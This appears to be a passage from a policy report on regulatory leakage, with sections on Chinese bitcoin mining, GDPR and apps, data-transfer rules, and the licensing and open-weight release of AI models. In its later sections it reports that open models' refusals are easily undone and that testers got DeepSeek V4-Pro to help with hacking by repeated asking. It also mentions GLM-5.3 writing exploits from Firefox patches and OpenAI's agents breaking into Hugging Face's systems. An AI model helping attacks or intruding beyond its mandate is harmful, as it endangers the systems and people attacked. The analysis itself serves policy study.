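In September 2021 China's reported share of mining jumped from zero to 22.3%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have rebuilt so much capacity in a month. It thinks many had never stopped and had spent the summer hiding their location by using virtual private networks to route traffic through other countries. Its figures imply that the network grew by about 16 exahashes per second from August to September, while China's reported mining grew by 30. Reported mining outside China therefore fell by about 14, which suggests that some of the machines counted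 as foreign had been in China all along.

By January 2022 the network was about as large as before the ban, and China's share was a little under half of what it had been in April. On these figures, the ban closed or drove out somewhat more than half of Chinese mining, and the rest continued covertly. Both numbers are uncertain, because some Chinese miners could still have been hiding in January in the same ways as in July. Germany and Ireland together had 9% of reported mining in August 2021, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either country. One of the four pools also stopped supplying data in November.

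Covert mining in China has continued. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* ranks China third at the end of 2025, with 14.1% of the network, and ForkLog (2026) reports 12% in April. The South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) cites cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in some energy-rich provinces. These later estimates aren't directly comparable with the Cambridge series because they also draw on machine sales and the software miners install, as Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains.

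The miners who did leave faced new restrictions before long. After power shortages in late 2021, Kazakhstan's government raised taxes on mining and began to crack down on unregistered operators.

### Apps and the EU's data protection law

The GDPR, which later delayed some AI models in Europe, took effect on 25 May 2018. It is a market-access rule that covers anyone who processes the personal data of EU residents. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tests directly whether the rule reduced entry, using quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019.

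The number of available apps fell by about a third between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. Launches of new apps fell by 47%. The researchers found new apps through Google's recommendations, often months late, which made recent launches look rarer than they were. They corrected for this by comparing only apps found equally soon after launch.

Google's removal of outdated apps is a serious alternative explanation for the exits. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point out that Google announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and then carried out the first large-scale removal of outdated apps in its store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, and half a million by the end of April, before the law applied. Apple's store had no comparable fall.

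The GDPR covered Apple's apps too, so Apple's store isn't quite the natural control group that the Oxford critique calls it. The comparison can still test whether the cause was specific to Google, and for exits it apparently was, at least in large part. The law might still have affected Google's store more, because Apple's $99 annual developer fee had steadily cleared out abandoned apps, while Google's one-time $25 fee let them accumulate until their owners had a reason to delete them. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. The GDPR therefore caused exits, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it removed a third of all apps.

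The finding about entry is stronger, because launches on Apple's store also fell by about half. Purging old apps doesn't reduce the number of new ones, and a stricter review at Google can't explain a decline at Apple. The timing is still a problem, because launches began falling on both stores well before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues expected this, since a developer who foresees higher costs next year has less reason to start an app now. But a maturing market, with millions of apps already competing, could also have caused the decline, and because the law's reach is worldwide, there are almost no unaffected apps to compare.

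One in 11 of the surveyed developers had decided not to launch an app they had already built. That is direct evidence of lost entry, though it suggests a smaller loss than 47%. The survey missed developers who had left the business and apps that nobody started.

The lost apps included good ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as launches overall, which suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. An estimate based on this finding puts the long-run loss to consumers at 32% of the value they get from apps. It assumes that the law caused the whole fall in entry and leaves out the value of better privacy.

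### Data centres and restrictions on data transfers

Many countries limit the transfer of personal data abroad. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, ask whether such laws lead companies to build data centres in the countries that adopt them. They used a language model to grade the strictness of each country's law and checked a sample of 20 by hand. Of the 158 countries in their data, 71 had adopted rules at least as strict as the GDPR's by 2024. They compared the number of new data centres in these countries, before and after adoption, with the number in countries without such rules at the time.

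Across all countries, a strict law was followed by 0.68 additional data centres a year, an increase of 21%. With a standard error of 0.965, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 fewer centres a year to 2.6 more, so the average effect could be zero or negative.

The authors then split the sample. In countries whose industries sell mainly to final consumers, and so presumably handle more personal data, the increase was 1.3 centres a year, or 33%. In the others it was close to zero. The result for consumer-facing economies is statistically significant on its own, but the authors tested six such subgroups, and at least one in six is fairly likely to look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the result is significant only if they also cap the most extreme values. Capping matters here because two thirds of the observations are zero and one is 189.

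Two further checks support the paper's explanation. Cryptocurrency mining centres, which process no personal data, did not increase after the laws, as they might have if governments had been trying to attract every kind of data centre. Construction also did not fall in neighbouring countries, so the new centres don't seem to have been diverted from them, though this check could not detect a shift between continents, such as from the United States to Europe. The main threat to the result is that governments often pass data laws together with other digital policies, which might themselves attract data centres.

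Kässi and Lehdonvirta also show that a rule can reduce total computing while increasing it at home. In their model, a company must do a minimum share of its computing locally, where it costs more. Suppose (with invented prices) that a unit costs $1.00 abroad and $1.20 at home, and that each 1% rise in the average price cuts total use by about 2%. If the required local share goes from 20% to 40%, the average price rises from $1.04 to $1.08 and total computing falls by 7%, but computing at home rises by 85%. If a unit cost $5 at home, the same change would cut the total by more than half, and domestic computing would fall slightly. Customers pay more in both cases, but the rule attracts investment only where local computing costs little more than foreign computing.

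### How close these industries are to frontier AI

| | How easily assets move | Dependence on one market | Number of firms | Home government's interest in keeping them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token issuers | Very easily; often only a registration | Low; investors worldwide | About 2,000 offerings after July 2017 | Low |
| Bitcoin miners | Easily | Almost none | Many, some very small | Negative; China wanted mining to stop |
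| App developers | Easily, but moving doesn't avoid the GDPR | Moderate; under 18% of Google Play revenue came from Europe | Very many; 4.1 million apps | Low for any one developer |
| Data-centre operators | Hardly at all once built | High; many services must run near their users | Large cloud companies and many smaller operators | High |
| Frontier developers | Weights easily, data centres hardly at all | High; the United States and Europe | A handful | Very high |

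Bitcoin miners showed the clearest response, but they resemble frontier developers least, so the speed at which they left China is no guide to how quickly AI training would leave a country. Chinese miners were used to moving. In 2020 Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 15% at the start of the rainy season, when hydropower is cheap, to 61% at its peak, and miners normally took their machines back to Xinjiang afterwards. A mining site also costs much less to build, at $0.7 million to $1 million per megawatt compared with $8 million to $15 million for an AI site, according to Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*. Mining can stop and restart whenever power is short, which most AI services can't. China was also trying to get rid of its miners, while the United States would probably try to stop a frontier developer from leaving.

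An analyst who used the mining data to measure leakage in August 2021 would have counted hidden Chinese machines as foreign ones. Estimates of where AI training takes place would have the same weakness if they relied on what developers report, particularly under a location-based rule, which gives developers a reason to misreport. Developers would find it harder to hide, though, because a frontier training run normally needs thousands of closely linked chips and a conspicuous amount of electricity, whereas covert miners scatter their machines over many small sites.

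Token sales are a fair comparison for a young AI company deciding where to register, because it has little to move besides its registration. They are a much weaker comparison for a company with data centres and thousands of employees.

The fall in app launches doesn't carry over to frontier AI models, because their fixed costs are so much higher. In the free-entry formula used earlier, fixed costs would have to rise to about 3.6 times their old level to cut the number of firms by 47%. They could conceivably rise that much for an app that one person built in a few weeks and that now needs legal advice. For a model that costs $1 billion to develop, compliance would have to cost $2.6 billion, whereas The Future Society's estimate for the largest models was €1.4 million. The app result is a better warning about what might happen if legislators extended frontier duties to small companies that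 build products on other developers' models.

The timing of the fall is relevant to large developers too. If companies respond when they first expect a rule, a study that starts when the rule takes effect will miss part of the response. Studies of how New York's and Illinois's laws affect entry should therefore start no later than the date each was signed.

Data centres are the closest match, although the evidence is statistically the weakest of the four. AI companies already process some European customers' data in Europe, and stricter transfer rules would probably lead them to rent or build more capacity there. The result doesn't extend to reporting rules, which don't require local computing, or to training, because a developer can train a model in Texas and run it in Frankfurt. Kässi and Lehdonvirta note that a country could gain data centres under such a law and remain just as dependent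 on foreign computing for frontier AI.

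## Open-weight models and the limits of a licence

Unlike a data centre, a model's weights are files that anyone can copy once the developer publishes them. After that, regulators cannot control the model through later orders, even if the company never relocates.

### Publishing compared with relocating

A developer that relocates takes its staff, bank accounts and computers to another jurisdiction, though the government it left may still be able to put pressure on it, as China did with Manus. A developer that publishes its weights keeps its staff and assets at home, where it must still obey the law and the government can fine it. But the model now exists in many copies, and nobody knows who holds them all.

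If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the Commerce Department's letter three days later could have stopped Anthropic from serving the model, but people who had already downloaded it could have kept using it. The department would also have had a weaker legal case, because US export controls generally don't cover technology that is already public.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer can no longer do after publishing a model's weights: monitor how people use the model, ban those who misuse it, fix flaws found in its safeguards, or withdraw it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after publication, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the institute's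 testers got it to comply without undoing this training, by asking again a few times.

Users benefit from the same permanence. They can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or retire it. Fable 5's customers did not have that assurance in June.

### Whom a rule can still reach

A licensing rule works as well on an open-weight developer as on any other until the developer publishes the model's weights. After that, a fine can only discourage it from publishing its next model, and a foreign developer with no staff or sales in the country has little reason to fear a fine.

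A government can also turn to the platforms where people download models. When Meta released its multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which process images as well as text, it withheld the rights to them from EU developers. Durner found in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that the model pages on Hugging Face, the largest of these platforms, blocked downloads from the EU. Such a block deters casual users, but others can get the files from a friend abroad, a file-sharing network or another platform, such as China's ModelScope.

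Cloud providers are a stronger point of control for the largest models. The weights of Hy3, an open model from Tencent, take up 598 gigabytes, or 300 in a compressed version (Willison, 2026, *tencent/Hy3*). The best graphics cards for home computers have about 32 gigabytes of memory, so even the compressed version would need ten of them. Most people therefore use such a model through a company that hosts it, and a government can order domestic hosts to stop. Customers who rent servers and install the model themselves are harder to control, because cloud providers don't normally inspect what their customers run. Customers can also use a foreign cloud.

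This control weakens as small models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

Businesses such as banks and hospitals would probably obey a ban on using a particular model, because they have auditors and reputations to protect, but the ban would not stop a criminal who has a copy. Once a model is public, rules work best on the users who are least likely to misuse it. That may be enough for a government that wants to limit the market share of foreign models, but not for one that wants to prevent cyberattacks.

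### How EU and state laws treat open weights

The EU's AI Act mostly places lighter duties on developers who publish their models. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. It is then exempt from the documentation duties but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* says many of the practices the Act requires are already common in open-source work.

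The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers have the full set of duties whether or not they publish the weights. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw such a model from the market, but if the model is open-weight, withdrawal would remove the download page and leave copies already downloaded in use.

Some of the best open models have stayed below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. It scored 148 on Epoch's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released five months earlier, scored 150 and took more than ten times as much computation by Epoch's rough estimate. A compute threshold can therefore cover a frontier model and miss an open model that nearly matches it a few months later. The Commission can designate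 a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities, but only case by case.

Some licences that developers call open source do not qualify for the exemption. Recital 102 of the Act requires that users can freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Willison finds it credible that Meta marketed Llama as open source partly to benefit from the exemption. Meta did have that incentive, but Llama 4's licence restricts who may use the model and makes very large companies ask for permission, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that do either.

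Someone who modifies a published model can become its provider under the Act and take on a provider's duties. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5 that would be about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 40% of what OpenAI used to train its own open model, gpt-oss-120b. A company that adapts a model to its customer-service records will use far less. Even a company that exceeds the threshold mainly has to document its own changes. The computation used for a modification is also a poor measure of its effect. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computation, so someone who publishes an unsafe version of a model will usually have no duties under this rule.

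California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Publishing them counts as deploying the model, so a covered developer must file the same report as for a hosted model. The law's security provisions concern unreleased weights, so they stop applying once the developer publishes them. New York's and Illinois's laws follow the same design. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is about 17 times Epoch's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5, so the law would probably affect an open model only if a company with far more computing power, such as Meta, published one.

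SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards the threshold, but it is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has to count the original training as well. The vetoed SB 1047 was more explicit. It would have made any company that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model responsible for the modified version.

### Licences that exclude countries

Developers sometimes use a model's licence to keep it out of a jurisdiction. In its use policy for Llama 4, Meta withholds rights to the multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. The policies for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 contain the same clause. The clause doesn't affect text-only models, as Meta's team indicated when a user asked about Llama 3.3 (ptrdvn, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*).

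Whether the clause applies depends on where a product's developer is based, regardless of where its customers are. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that an American company may build a product with these models, sell it in the EU and have staff in its Paris office work on it. A start-up headquartered in Paris may not build the same product. An engineer in the American company's Paris office may use the model at work but not for a hobby project at home, though she may use finished products that contain it. European customers therefore lose little, while European developers lose a free component that their American competitors can use. The start-up could regain the rights by moving its main office to London, but switching to another open model would be much cheaper.

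Tencent has used a broader exclusion. Its licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator, grants no rights in the EU, the UK or South Korea (Tencent, 2025), and its January 2025 licence for a 3D model excludes the same places. The exclusion in the image licence also applies to the model's output, so a Brazilian advertising agency could use the model to make a poster for São Paulo but could not display that poster in Berlin.

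The clause changes little in practice for an individual. A student in Seoul who downloads the image generator has no permission to use it, but Tencent would have to find the student and sue in Hong Kong over a model it gives away. A company in Seoul faces more risk, because investors, customers or a future buyer may have lawyers check its licences.

A licence clause that excludes the EU can help the developer even if many people ignore it. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. The developer's duties under the AI Act can therefore pass to the company that ignored the clause.

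### Was regulation the reason?

In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal models in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* attributed this to privacy rules and noted that Meta still planned to serve the UK, which has similar rules. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* attributed the Llama 4 clause excluding the EU to the AI Act, but this was the site's inference. Meta's plan to serve the UK fits the AI Act explanation, because the UK has no such act, and it also fits the privacy explanation if Meta expected privacy regulators to be stricter in the EU. GovAI found that data protection law caused most delays, at Meta more than elsewhere, which makes the privacy explanation somewhat more likely.

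Tencent gives no reason in either licence for excluding the three markets. It has no obvious commercial motive for turning away free users in rich markets, so regulation is the likely explanation. AI legislation alone can't explain the exclusions, because the UK had nothing comparable to the general AI law that South Korea's parliament passed in December 2024. All three markets do have strict data protection laws.

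Both companies have since dropped these restrictions for newer models. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that Tencent removed the geographical limits of Hy3's April 2026 preview when it released the full version under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use the model anywhere. On Tencent's page for the model, a user in the EU thanked the company for listening to feedback. Tencent is also working with a South Korean company, Cafe24, to offer Hy3 to businesses.

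ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) records that in July Meta changed the terms of its hosted service to remove a ban on multimodal access in the EU. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that in August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model small enough to run on a laptop, also under Apache 2.0. The older Llama models still have their EU clause.

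The AI Act's duties for new models had applied for about a year when the two companies made these changes, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them eight days before Muse Glimmer came out. The duties evidently didn't prevent either company from offering these models in Europe. Competition may better explain the change. By mid-2026 European developers could choose from several capable models with unrestricted licences, such as Kimi K2.6, and had little reason to accept a licence that excluded them.

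### How far open models are behind

If a government withholds a model, the benefit depends on how soon an equally capable open model appears. Epoch AI estimated how far open models lagged behind the best models of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025.

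This method can count an open model as having caught up with a closed one even if its score is slightly lower, as long as the difference is within the margin of error. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index when it came out in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5, so it counts as having caught up if the margin is wide enough. When Epoch required an open model to score strictly higher, the average gap grew to six months.

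AISI tested the models' hacking skills by giving them 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and by having them attack simulated computer networks without human help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests.

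| What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months; 6 by the stricter method |
| General capability, DeepSeek's own estimate (Gordon) | 3 to 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking skills, GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The real gap in general capability may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions aren't public, possibly because their developers optimise more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. Epoch also can't include some of US developers' best models, because they are unreleased. CAISI, the US government's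 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

The gap could also change. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026.

### What a refusal buys

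Suppose a government refuses a licence for a model that its developer planned to release on 1 January, and a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model on 1 May. The refusal has delayed public access to those capabilities by four months. If the model's main danger is its hacking skill, and published models take seven months to match that skill, the delay lasts until August.

The same reasoning limits how much harm a developer does by publishing. Suppose a model published in January would help criminals attack a certain type of server until its owners replace it two years later. If an equally capable foreign model would have appeared in May anyway, publishing the first model adds only four of those 24 months of harm. Hosting the model would add less, since a developer that noticed the attacks after a month could withdraw it. Officials could therefore reasonably license a model for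 hosted use but refuse permission to publish its weights.

The example assumes that foreign developers will continue to publish their best models, which isn't certain. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's service, although Alibaba has published many smaller models. China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover the core technology of the largest models. If officials applied them to published weights, a refusal in the United States could cause a delay of much more than four months.

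It also assumes that foreign developers don't need the refused model to catch up. According to Gordon, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of distilling their models, which means training on the models' answers. Suppose copying a released model saves a follower three months. If nobody outside the developer can use the model, the follower needs seven months instead of four to catch up, and the refusal gains seven months. But if the government refuses one model and a similar one remains on sale, followers can copy that one and lose almost no time.

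Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Moonshot's latest model is weak at exploiting software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview offers a possible test, because Anthropic gave only selected partners access to it. If open models take much longer to match Mythos Preview than they took to match models on general sale, distillation was probably important.

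Refusing a licence could also speed up foreign developers by sending them customers and revenue. The four-month figure comes from a period when the United States was not refusing licences, so it doesn't include this effect.

### Would the market go to foreign models?

After the June order against Anthropic, Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint predicted that the order would "push scale for Chinese open-source models", Gordon reports. OpenRouter traffic didn't show that shift in June, but customers would have more reason to switch if a licensing rule repeatedly kept American models off the market. Open models are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

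Whether American developers would lose their home market depends on whom the rule covers. If only companies that train models in the United States need a licence, their American customers can switch to an unlicensed Chinese model. If anyone who offers a model to Americans needs one, American hosts and businesses can't use the unlicensed Chinese model. Under either rule, customers in other countries could still choose the Chinese model, so American developers would lose sales abroad.

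Supporters of a licence can reply that even four months are valuable. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. The fixes need to reach users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

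Open models help defenders too, so withholding them does some harm. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

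A further argument for the licence is that few people can run the largest open models privately, as the size of Hy3 shows. But anyone can pay a host to run one, and AISI's figures show that this costs little. The hardware requirement mainly makes people depend on hosts, which can monitor their customers and be regulated by a government. A serious criminal group could afford its own servers, but most amateurs would have to wait until a similar model fits on a home computer before they could run one without a host.

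### The dispute over motives

In 2026 critics increasingly questioned whether American developers that warn about open models are protecting the public or their own sales. In August Mark Zuckerberg released a 6,500-word essay with Muse Glimmer, arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. Nolan (2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*) interprets this as criticism of competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In November Stokel-Walker (2026, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) pointed out that the large US developers are warning about risk while cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial lead.

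They do have a commercial interest. In AISI's tests, the tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A company that charges the higher price would gain from a rule that kept the cheaper model away from its customers.

But the rules these companies have supported so far would do little to achieve that. The Illinois law that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed puts its main duties on large developers, including them. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models covers closed models but not open ones, according to The Next Web, so it burdens OpenAI and Anthropic more than their open-weight competitors. OpenAI has also published open models. The accusation would be more convincing if the companies called for a licence requirement for publishing weights or a ban on hosting Chinese models.

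Meta also has commercial reasons for its position. Nolan reports that Meta's recent models have fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that it wants to reassure investors. A company whose models trail its rivals' has less to lose by giving them away, especially if it makes its money from advertising. Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on foreign open models but wants Washington to remove "hurdles" for American ones, including limits on training data. Removing those hurdles would also lower Meta's costs. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

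The companies' motives are a reason to check their claims about risk against other evidence. AISI, which doesn't sell models, found that open models are useful for hacking and that their safeguards barely hindered it. CAISI is a less neutral source because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology. Still, its joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with AISI didn't wholly favour either side of the dispute. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at hacking but helped with attacks without any resistance.
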